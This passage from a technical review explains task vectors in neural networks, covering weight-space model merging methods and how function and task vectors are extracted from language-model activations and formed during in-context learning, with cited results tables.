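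*TIES-Merging* (2023) addresses both problems by separating each task vector into signs and magnitudes. Suppose a third task, C, changes the fourth weight by +0.02. The method first trims the smallest entries of each vector, which would remove C's change. It then chooses a sign for each weight by comparing the total size of the remaining positive and negative changes, here 0.1 and 0.2, so it chooses negative. It averages only the changes with that sign, which keeps A's change of −0.2 and discards B's.

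As *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) describes it, DARE drops entries at random, regardless of their importance, and enlarges the rest to keep the expected size of the update the same. If it drops 90%, it multiplies the remaining entries by 10. Two vectors treated this way both change the same weight in only about 1% of positions, so direct collisions are rare. The method depends on fine-tuning having spread its changes redundantly over many weights.

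Both methods look at weights one at a time, but a layer's weights form a matrix that acts as a whole. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, therefore split each layer's part of a task vector by singular value decomposition:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one input direction v and adds to the output along one direction u, with strength σ. A few strong components produce most of the effect, and keeping about 10% of the data preserved 99% of the accuracy. Two tasks interfere when their components point in similar directions, even if few individual weights conflict. The merging method keeps each task's strongest components and makes them perpendicular to those of the other tasks before adding them together.

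This also shows why the cosine similarity of two whole task vectors can be misleading. McClendon cites a finding from *No Task Left Behind* (2025) that cosine similarity is only weakly related to the gain from merging, because vectors that are nearly perpendicular overall can overlap in their strongest components. Liu and colleagues' analysis gives another reason. In the linear approximation, one task's vector must be perpendicular to the gradients for the other task's inputs, and comparing the two task vectors only roughly tests this.

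TaLoS, a method from Iurada and colleagues, intervenes earlier, during fine-tuning. It scores each weight by how strongly the model's output responds to it, using the average squared gradient on the task's data. It then freezes the sensitive weights and trains only the least sensitive 1–10%. The least sensitive weights are largely the same whichever task provides the data. When Iurada and colleagues deleted the tenth of the weights that one dataset identified as least sensitive, accuracy held up on the other datasets too. Training these weights should therefore have little effect on other tasks, although their many small effects together are enough to learn a new one. The method cannot repair a model that has already been fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

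### How close merged models come to the specialists

Iurada and colleagues compared these approaches, except task singular vectors, on the eight image tasks and a set of language tasks. Each cell shows the merged model's average accuracy, followed by its normalised accuracy.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 47.7 | 65.5 | 51.7 |
| Plain addition | 71.3 / 76.9 | 86.1 / 90.1 | 75.4 / 85.3 |
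| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.7 / 85.9 | 88.3 / 93.0 | 69.4 / 79.0 |
| TIES | 74.8 / 82.8 | 88.2 / 92.6 | 74.3 / 86.4 |
| DARE | 70.9 / 76.6 | 86.0 / 90.0 | 76.2 / 86.5 |
| TaLoS | 79.7 / 90.7 | 88.4 / 95.2 | 79.1 / 90.6 |

DARE hardly differs from plain addition on images. TaLoS does best throughout, but its merged models still lose between 5% and 9% of the specialists' accuracy. The choice of method matters less in the larger image model, where even plain addition keeps 90% of that accuracy.

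A method can raise normalised accuracy by weakening the specialists. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update towards being perpendicular. With the penalty, the normalised accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose from 89.2% to 100.1%, which they interpret as almost no interference. The merged model's actual accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 88.2%. Dividing actual accuracy by normalised accuracy implies that the specialists' average accuracy fell from about 94% to 88%, so more than half of the gain in normalised accuracy came from weaker specialists.

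The same caution applies to the highest published figures. Wang and colleagues report a merged ViT-L/14 that reached 100.1% of its own specialists' accuracy, using tangent-space vectors and scaling factors learned from unlabelled data. Its absolute accuracy was 91.8%, while their figures imply about 94.3% for ordinary specialists. With ViT-B/32, the same method scored 86.7%, against about 90.8% for ordinary specialists. The best merged models on this benchmark, which now use more than simple vector addition, are thus about two to four points short of ordinary specialists.

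Results on this benchmark are a poor guide to merging large language models. In Hitit and colleagues' study, TIES usually beat the original model, but barely, and plain addition gained more. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that merging with TIES and DARE severely damaged models' ability to use external tools. One combination of the two scored 0% on one measure of a tool-use benchmark and 72% on another. *Souper-Model* promotes a rival method, simple averaging of carefully chosen models, but Hitit and colleagues also found little benefit from TIES. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that merged models keep their source models' abilities most consistently when the tasks are related. This is easier to explain with Li and colleagues' aligned tasks than with strict disentanglement.

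### Are weight task vectors skills?

Successful addition shows that the weight changes do not interfere with each other on the tested inputs, but it does not show that each vector is a single skill. Suppose the vectors for digits, cars and satellite images are perfectly disentangled. By definition, the sum of the first two is also disentangled from the third, although it contains two abilities. The digit vector could likewise combine several simpler abilities that fine-tuning happened to produce together.

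The weights that a task vector changes don't show where the model stores the relevant ability, either. Iurada and colleagues also tested LoTA, which trains the weights that matter most to a task. In ViT-B/32, its merged model scored 64.9%, nearly 15 points below TaLoS, which trains the weights that matter least to any task. A vector may merge well because it avoids the parts of the model that other tasks depend on.

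The assumption that tasks have separate inputs is doubtful for language models. A model may have to translate a sentence in one prompt and summarise it in another, so the tasks differ only in the instruction or examples around the same text. The task vectors for translation and summarisation can then be disentangled only if each vector's effect on the model depends on that surrounding context.

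## How is a task vector extracted from a model's activations?

Unlike a weight task vector, an activation-space vector can be extracted without fine-tuning, by running the model on some prompts. The difficulty is separating the task information from everything else in the same hidden states. After the prompt France → Paris, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →, the hidden state at the last arrow also reflects the word Egypt, the format of the list and whatever the model usually computes at an arrow. Extraction methods differ mainly in how they remove this other information.

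### Saving a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues use a few examples of one task and a dummy query to produce a single hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J.

1. Write a prompt with the examples, followed by a dummy query and an arrow. If the task is to name the colour of a food, the prompt could be apple → red, lime → green, plum →.
2. Run the model and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L.
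3. Write a second prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow, such as corn →.
4. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with the saved one. The remaining layers then produce the answer.

The first prompt does not mention corn, so the saved state cannot contain the answer for corn. The second prompt has no examples for the later layers to attend to. So if the model answers "yellow" more often with the saved state than without it, that state must have supplied information about the task. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

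They chose L by measuring accuracy at different layers on a separate set of queries. A middle layer should work best. In an early layer, the arrow's hidden state still contains little information from the examples. After the final layer, that state alone determines the next word, so the model would name the colour of a plum whatever the query. The three LLaMA models did best at a similar intermediate layer, although they have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

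The tests covered 18 tasks of four kinds (letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge) and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. Every correct answer was a single token. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With the bare prompt alone, their accuracy was 10–20%. LLaMA 13B averaged 15% across the 18 tasks with the bare prompt, 79% with the vector and 87% with the examples.

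Results vary much more between individual tasks. GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 100% of the time with the vector and 86% with the examples, but it converted letters to lower case correctly 46% of the time with the vector and 100% with the examples. Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, scored slightly lower with the vector than with the examples when translating from Spanish to English (76% against 82%) and much lower from English to Spanish (26% against 76%).

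### Injecting the wrong task

In ordinary use, the examples are still in the prompt, so the later layers could read them directly and ignore the task information at the arrow. The tests in which Hendel and colleagues injected the vector of a conflicting task also provide evidence about whether this happens.

In one pairing, the examples showed how to pick the last item from a list, while the injected vector came from a prompt about picking the first. The model performed the injected task 78% of the time. In another, the examples asked for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a prompt about capital letters. The model performed the injected task 77% of the time. Without an injection, it had followed the examples 95% and 92% of the time, respectively. The researchers conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely ignores the examples, though the examples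 may have lowered the 78% and 77% figures.

The list result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three LLaMA models already gave the first item in 77% to 96% of cases from a bare prompt, with no examples or injected vector. An injection that only erased the information about last items might therefore have had the same effect. This objection does not apply to capital letters or to the gerunds in the third pairing, because the models almost never give either from a bare prompt.

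### Selecting attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar method, averaging the hidden state at the last token over many prompts for one task and adding the average to the hidden state of a prompt without examples. Adding it at layer 12 made GPT-J produce antonyms 24.3% of the time. They then looked for a part of the hidden state that had a stronger effect. The resulting procedure starts from prompts for many tasks and produces one function vector per task.

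1. For each task t, write 100 prompts with ten example pairs and a query, and use only prompts that the model answers correctly. Record the output a(ℓ, j) of every attention head at the last token, and average it over the task's prompts:

   āₜ(ℓ, j) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ a(ℓ, j)(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

2. Write 25 corrupted prompts per task, in which the outputs are shuffled so that France, for example, comes before Santiago. Record the probability of the right answer y to the query.

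3. Run each corrupted prompt again, once for every head, and replace that head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of y is the head's causal indirect effect:

   CIE(ℓ, j) = P(y | corrupted prompt, head set to āₜ(ℓ, j)) − P(y | corrupted prompt)

4. Average this effect over the corrupted prompts of each task and then over all tasks. The result is the head's average indirect effect, AIE(ℓ, j). Rank the heads by it and put the highest into a set A.

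5. Add up the average outputs of the heads in A:

   vₜ = Σ āₜ(ℓ, j), summed over the heads in A

To apply the vector, one adds it to the last token's hidden state after one layer, so that h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + vₜ.

Suppose the model gives Cairo a probability of 10% after a corrupted prompt, and 16% when one head's normal output is restored. That head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is 0.06. Because step 4 averages over tasks, the same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ.

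Researchers choose how many heads to include in A. In GPT-J, accuracy on many tasks stopped improving much at about 10 heads, though some tasks gained from more. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B and 100 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% of the heads in each model. They added the vector about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

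| Model | Heads | No examples, without and with the vector | Shuffled examples, without and with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 50 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

The scoring covers only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J is therefore the share of its in-context ability that the vector reproduces, not its accuracy on all queries. Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include the other queries. On prompts without examples, the vectors did less well on 34 further tasks, with 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

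The vectors work much better with shuffled examples than with none. A shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer wanted, so the vector has to add less information. Some tasks can also be guessed from the shuffled words, which helps explain why the models did fairly well on these prompts without any vector.

### Adding or replacing

Adding the average of the whole hidden state in the same way raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to only 9.5%. With shuffled examples, accuracy reached 79.5%. The 9.5% is surprising because Hendel and colleagues also used the whole hidden state and recovered most of the accuracy that models, including GPT-J, reach with in-context examples.

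The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state, while Todd and colleagues added to it. Two hidden states from the same layer have much in common whatever the task, so adding one to the other roughly doubles the common part, and the later layers receive a state unlike any they normally process. A sum of ten head outputs contains much less of this common part. The 9.5% result therefore shows that a hidden state is a poor vector to add, but it does not show that the state lacks information about the task.

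### Why injection fails in late layers

Function vectors have a strong effect when Todd and colleagues add them in early or middle layers, and almost none in late ones. The drop is sharpest in the largest models. They conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow, rather than containing the answer itself. That computation cannot take place if few layers remain.

The alternative is that the vector is a fixed offset between words, such as one that leads from any country to its capital. The residual stream carries anything added to it through to the output, so an offset should work as well in the last layer as in any other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's vectors for capitals do behave like this. According to Todd and colleagues, these vectors work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones.

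Antonyms provide a separate argument against treating a function vector as a simple offset between word vectors. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big". Then 2v = 0, so v would be zero and have no effect. Yet a single function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms in both directions, so its effect on the later layers must be more than an offset.

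### Contrasting pairs of texts

Liu, Ye and colleagues' in-context vectors isolate the task by subtraction. In Brumley and colleagues' reimplementation, the method starts from pairs of texts and produces a direction for the hidden states.

1. Collect k pairs of texts (xᵢ, yᵢ), where only yᵢ shows the desired behaviour, such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. For a task such as capitalisation, both texts contain the same question, but xᵢ ends in a few random words and yᵢ in the right answer.
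2. Run the model on all the texts and subtract the hidden states within each pair: dᵢ = h(yᵢ) − h(xᵢ).
3. Find the principal direction of the differences, which is the vector v of length 1 that makes Σ(v · dᵢ)² as large as possible.
4. While the model answers a new query, add λv to the hidden states at every layer and every token position, with a strength λ chosen by experiment.

If activations had only two dimensions, the differences from three pairs could be (2.0, 0.1), (1.8, −0.2) and (2.1, 0.1). The principal direction would then be very close to (1, 0). It keeps what the three pairs have in common and drops the second entry, which depends on the particular sentences.

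Brumley and colleagues tested this on a detoxification task with Llama 2 7B. A classifier judged 67.2% of the outputs acceptable without a vector, 96.2% with an in-context vector and 40.5% with a function vector, though the last figure varied greatly between runs. The 96.2% excludes the worst outputs, because they graded only texts whose wording was varied enough, leaving out those that had collapsed into repetition. They accepted results for an in-context vector if at least 60% of its texts passed this variety check. The same rule applies to the in-context vector's high score for turning negative reviews into positive text. In both tasks, the in-context vector considerably reduced the average variety of the wording.

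The format of the pairs also matters. With pairs in the original format, an in-context vector gave 25.9% accuracy on capitalisation, slightly below the 28.8% without any vector. The question format described in step 1 raised accuracy to 66.5%. On toxicity and reviews, however, the question format could make the model's language break down completely, even at low strength. The original format kept the text more fluent but changed the behaviour somewhat less.

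The choice of layers also affects the two methods differently. In-context vectors always became weaker when Brumley and colleagues added them to fewer layers. Adding function vectors to more than one layer made them work less well on capitals, antonyms and similar tasks. But on the toxicity and review tasks, function vectors worked better when added in the middle of the model than at the usual point a third of the way through, and better still when added to two middle layers at once.

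The scores used to select heads give some indication of where function vectors will fail. Brumley and colleagues added up the causal indirect effects of the 20 most influential heads for each task. The total was high for capitals, where function vectors work well, and low for toxicity, where they do not. If restoring individual heads barely recovers the right answer, the sum of their outputs is unlikely to recover it either.

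### Subtracting what a head normally does

Measuring indirect effects is slow because the model has to process every corrupted prompt again for each head, which takes 448 extra runs per prompt in GPT-J. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) proposes a method that needs one run per prompt and no corrupted prompts.

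They first estimate what each head usually adds to the hidden state at a given token, averaged over a large sample of web text. They call this estimate the head's mean field. Their task prompts end in a colon, so the relevant estimate is what the head usually adds at a colon. The head's deviation on task t is

rₜ(ℓ, j) = āₜ(ℓ, j) − (the head's expected output at a colon)

They rank the heads by the length of this deviation vector, add up the vectors of the top ten heads, and inject the sum as a function vector. They assume that a head that behaves unusually on a task's prompts carries information about that task.

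In GPT-J, the method performed about as well as the older one. It selected four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had published, depending on the task. The new vectors reached 85% on antonyms, 77% on capitals and 97% on past tenses, compared with 86%, 76% and 100% for the published heads. Random sets of ten heads scored at most 1%.

In Gemma-2-2B, a newer and smaller model, the two rankings shared only two or three heads out of ten. Adler and colleagues tested the choice of heads separately from the way the vector is built. Each percentage comes from 120 queries without examples.

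| Task | Heads by causal effect, plain averages | Heads by causal effect, deviations | Heads by deviation, plain averages | Heads by deviation, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Capitals | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tenses | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Country to language | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Country to currency | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

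The complete older method (first column of figures) averages 38% over the six tasks and the complete new one (last column) averages 39%, but their scores differ widely on individual tasks. On capitals, the older method scored 91% and the new one 1%, so the heads that behaved most unusually there had almost no effect on the answer. On past tenses, the new method scored much higher. Choosing heads by causal effect and then subtracting their expected output gave the best average, 58%. This suggests that the subtraction is more useful for cleaning up the vector than for finding the heads, although six tasks in one model are too few to be sure.

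Adler and colleagues measured causal effects with fewer prompts than Todd and colleagues had used, and separately for each task, which may have made the resulting ranking less reliable. However, this shortcut recovered seven or eight of the ten published heads in GPT-J, so it is not clearly unfair.

A function vector sums the outputs of heads from several layers and is injected at a single layer. Adler and colleagues also tried adding each head's vector at that head's own layer, which raised average accuracy in Gemma-2-2B from 44% to 57% across all the combinations. Some of what function vectors fail to reproduce may therefore be lost in the summing.

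Extraction worked only partly in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model. With the deviation vector for capitals, the model named a capital city on all 120 queries, but almost always the wrong one. The vector conveyed what kind of answer to give, but the model could not use it to match each country to its capital.

### What the methods assume

Hendel and colleagues' procedure can succeed only if the model gathers information about the task at one token position in one layer, and a model can learn from examples without doing so. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on artificial tasks such as linear regression, where the model must infer a formula from pairs of numbers. A hidden state saved from these models was nearly useless on a new query.

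The researchers then changed the training so that the model also had to predict an answer from a new query and a hidden state saved at a layer they had chosen. The saved state now worked almost as well as the examples, except at the first few layers. So when researchers can't extract a vector, the model may still represent the task in a more scattered form.

The function vector method assumes that a small set of attention heads carries the task, though the task need not be contained in one hidden state. It also assumes that averaging each head's output and adding the averages together loses nothing important. The in-context vector method assumes that the desired change has the same direction for every input. This is plausible for changing tone but less so for naming capitals, because the difference between a wrong and a right answer depends on the country.

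### Matching the model's probabilities

Accuracy is a coarse way to judge an extracted vector, because it records only the model's top answer. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a good vector should reproduce all the probabilities that the model would give with examples in the prompt. Their measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

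d = average over queries of Σ P(c | examples) log[P(c | examples) / P(c | vector)], summed over the possible labels c

Suppose a model given examples assigns a film review a 90% chance of being positive, and the same model given a task vector instead assigns it 60%. Both answers count as "positive", so accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about 0.23. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. Computing the divergence doesn't require correct labels for the test queries.

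They calculated the measure for four extraction methods, including activation task vectors and function vectors, on four text classification tasks and two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They repeated each extraction with 20 different sets of examples. Sets that gave a lower divergence also tended to give higher accuracy, with most correlations above 0.6 in magnitude. The measure can therefore help choose between vectors without labelled test data, though it inherits any mistakes the model makes when given examples.

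Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to reduce the divergence. They run the model on a set of unlabelled queries, each time with and without the examples, and record the hidden state after the final layer. A regression finds the matrix W that best predicts the difference between the two states from the state without examples. For a new query x, the method adds

v(x) = W h(x)

to the final hidden state h(x). Across eight classification tasks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods.

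The method works after the last layer, where a function vector has almost no effect. A fixed vector added there favours the same words whatever the query, and no later layers remain to combine it with the query. In this method, the matrix W combines them, so v(x) changes with the query. But W is fitted by regression on many queries, so it is partly the researchers' construction and not just something the model computed. The method also uses a matrix and a different vector for every query instead of one vector per task, which makes it less suitable for testing whether two tasks lie close together.

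## How does a model form a task vector from examples and use it?

In a prompt such as "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →", attention heads carry the task information from the example pairs to the last arrow, where later layers combine it with the word "Egypt". Researchers have studied these steps in large language models and in small models they trained for the purpose.

### Collecting evidence from the examples

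Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured how much each example contributes to a function vector, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a separate function vector for every prompt by adding up the selected heads' outputs at the last token. They then let the last token attend to only one example and the query, which gave a partial vector vᵢ for example i. The full vector was close to a weighted sum of the partial ones:

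v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

They fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt, not a particular example. The average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925. Injecting the sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the actual vector's effect on accuracy.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current token ("query" here does not mean the item to be answered), and a key vector and a value vector at each token it can attend to. The better a token's key matches the query vector, the more of that token's value the head adds to its output.

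On ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads usually attend more to recent examples. To test whether content also matters, Wang and colleagues used prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. A pair such as cut → cut could illustrate either the past tense or simple copying, whereas go → went rules out copying. In prompts with ten present–past pairs, the three unambiguous pairs received 61% of the attention. When the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% expected if attention were spread evenly. In another task, the heads attended more to the unambiguous examples even without this exchange, so some of the effect comes from the examples themselves.

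The exchange could improve the function vector by changing where the heads look or what they bring back. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took queries and keys either from a normal run or from one without the exchange, and made the same choice independently for values. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy with the resulting vector, where a = 1 means normal queries and keys, and b = 1 means normal values. The contribution of queries and keys is then

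φ = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Suppose accuracy is 60% with only normal queries and keys, 45% with only normal values, 70% with both, and 40% with neither. Normal queries and keys add 20 points without normal values and 25 points with them, so their contribution is the average, ½(20 + 25) = 22.5 points. Values contribute the other 7.5. In the experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, queries and keys usually contributed more, while the change in values sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

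In these experiments, attention favoured examples that revealed the task. Theoretical models of in-context learning often assume instead that it favours examples whose inputs resemble the new input. But the tasks were all simple word mappings, and resemblance may matter more in tasks where the answer varies smoothly with the input.

### Just before the answer

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the task vector builds up gradually as the model reads more examples. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and prompts that marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They saved hidden states at the formatting tokens and inserted each one at the same token in a prompt without examples.

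Only the state at the colon just before the answer reliably made the model perform the task. States from the other formatting tokens gave accuracy near zero on most tasks, even though a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of them. So the model carries information about the task through much of the prompt, but mostly puts it into a directly usable form just before it answers.

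This contrast depends partly on the test, because a state inserted at an early token can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. Li and colleagues therefore also moved states from other tokens to the final colon. The state from the colon after "Q" partly worked there, so the two kinds of information are not sharply separated.

The usable vector improves with more examples. On 12 of 14 short-answer tasks, its effect rose roughly in step with the models' ordinary accuracy as the number of examples grew to 32. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, where the vector recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that one hidden state does not capture.

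When an answer has several unrelated parts, the model prepares them one at a time. When it had to give an antonym and then name a company, the state from the colon supported only the antonym. A state saved at the comma before a later part and inserted at the same comma gave 20% to 46% accuracy on that part, compared with less than 1% for the state from the colon.

Function vectors showed the same timing in Qwen3 models, but Li and colleagues could not get them to work in Gemma 3 on prompts without examples. They suspect that the vectors must be injected more strongly because of Gemma 3's normalisation and the growing size of its hidden states. Activation task vectors worked in the Gemma 3 models, which fits this explanation, since a saved hidden state replaces the old one and already has the right size. The failure is therefore better evidence of a problem with how researchers build and inject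 function vectors than evidence that Gemma 3 does not represent tasks.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Before the work on function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its ability to continue a repeated sequence, [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If Santiago followed Chile earlier in the text, an induction head at the next Chile attends to Santiago and makes it a likely continuation. Copying alone cannot complete Egypt →, because Cairo does not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues argued that the same heads have a broader role in in-context learning.

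Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored heads for induction by how strongly they attended to the right token in repeated random sequences, and for function vectors by their average indirect effect. When they took the top 2% of heads on each score, seven models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the others was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since heads in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

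This correlation can make the results of disabling heads misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced induction heads' outputs with their averages, accuracy fell more than when they did the same to random heads. But when they left intact the induction heads that also ranked as function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell no more than it did with random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy when they left the induction heads intact.

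Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues partly because they used a different measure. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy after ten examples. When Yin and Steinhardt tried the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights. We therefore can't conclude that a head helps a model learn a task from examples just because it helps with long texts.

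### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

For classification tasks, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) divides the work of attention heads into task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning means learning which label goes with which kind of text.

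Their method uses the unembedding vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary, with which the model scores the final hidden state. Let a be a head's output, u the unembedding vector of a label, and P the projection onto the subspace that the labels' vectors span. The two scores are

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average over wrong labels of a · (u(right) − u(wrong)) / ‖Pa‖

A head with a high recognition score pushes the hidden state towards the labels in general, while one with a high learning score pushes it towards the right label more than the wrong ones.

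In Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of each kind of head and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads. They use this overlap to explain why disabling induction heads is so harmful, and their explanation is close to Yin and Steinhardt's.

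A successful injection on a classification task does not necessarily show that the vector contains the rule linking texts to labels. Without examples in the prompt, a vector made from recognition heads brought accuracy back to about the level with examples, while one made from learning heads helped less. Once the model's answers are limited to "positive" and "negative", what it has already learned is often enough to choose between them. The learning heads' vector worked better when the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment.

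### Identifying the task and carrying it out

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe earlier layers as encoding the task and later layers as decoding it, which means using the encoded information. They measure the quality of the encoding by task decodability. For each hidden state, they find the ten nearest neighbours among states from all the tasks, and count how often most of those neighbours come from the same task as that state.

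They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B with two groups of similar tasks. In one group, the model had to find the first word of a given class, such as a noun, in a sentence. In the other, it had to apply a logical operation, such as AND, to two binary numbers. They then fine-tuned the first ten or last ten of the model's 32 layers, or changed the prompt to make the task easier to identify. Each cell in the table shows average decodability, followed by percentage accuracy with four examples.

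| Version | Word classes | Binary operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 / 25.5 | 0.43 / 26.2 |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 / 69.4 | 0.85 / 90.2 |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 / 33.9 | 0.43 / 66.3 |
| Changed prompt | 0.97 / 34.4 | 0.90 / 57.2 |

Fine-tuning the early layers helped most, as predicted. However, the changed prompt gave the highest decodability but only 34.4% accuracy on word classes, so a model can identify a task and still do it badly. Fine-tuning the last layers raised accuracy on binary operations by 40 points without improving the encoding. Accuracy can therefore be limited by how well the model encodes the task or by how well it carries the task out, and decodability measures only the encoding.

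### How the mechanism develops during training

Han and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict a number from 16 input numbers, of which only four mattered. The model had to infer from the examples which of four possible groups of four inputs was the right one. Early in training, the hidden states for the four groups overlapped, and the model behaved as if all 16 inputs could matter. When the states for one group separated from the rest, the model's error on that group dropped abruptly, and it began to use a method suited to four inputs. The other groups followed later. After the states had separated, inserting the average state of the wrong group raised the error sharply, so the model was using the separation. In checkpoints from the training of OLMo-7B, a much larger language model, accuracy also rose as the task became easier to decode from the hidden states, but both changes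 were gradual.

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test whether function-vector heads would still form without it. Accuracy with examples began to improve when the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads, so early in-context learning must rely at least partly on something other than function-vector heads.

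Researchers can trace almost the whole process in a two-layer transformer. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained one on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten possible states. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain is a task, and the model must infer from the sequence which chain produced it.

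One solution is to memorise all the chains and recognise the right one. The model did this with a circuit that they call a task recognition head:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors into the task vector, φ. The last multilayer perceptron, ψ, then combines φ with the current state sₙ. When Gibson and colleagues took φ from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the model processed a sequence of chain A, the model predicted according to B. "Recognition" here means identifying a task seen in training, whereas Yang and colleagues use the word to mean identifying a set of labels.

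The other solution uses an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came after them. This method needs no task vector and also works for chains that the model has never seen. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them from the start. With more chains, it learned the general method first. If training continued long enough, it would then switch to memorising, provided there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains.

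Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two circuits. Slowing the development of the general circuit doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the model the chain's identity raised the threshold about tenfold. So task vectors are only one way to learn from context, and whether they form depends on the training data. The training objective matters too, since in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* a saved state became useful only after the researchers trained the model to use one.

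### A Bayesian account

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, propose a theory of what the hidden states contain while the model is still unsure of the task. It applies to models trained on sequences from K tasks, without being told which task produced which sequence. After t tokens, the hidden state in a middle layer should be

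h(t) ≈ μ(t) + Σₖ βₖ(t) θₖ + ν(sₜ)

Here μ(t) is the average hidden state at that position over all tasks, and ν(sₜ) depends only on the current token. The weights βₖ(t) are zero or positive and add up to 1. The task vectors θₖ are limits for long sequences:

θₖ = lim (E[h(t) | task k] − μ(t)) as t → ∞

Each task vector is the difference between the average state for its task and the average for all tasks, so the vectors sum to zero. The theory consists of four properties that researchers can test separately.

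1. After a long context, the task and the current token together determine the hidden state.
2. Their contributions simply add, so the token term is the same for every task.
3. After a short context, the task part of the state is a weighted mix of the task vectors.
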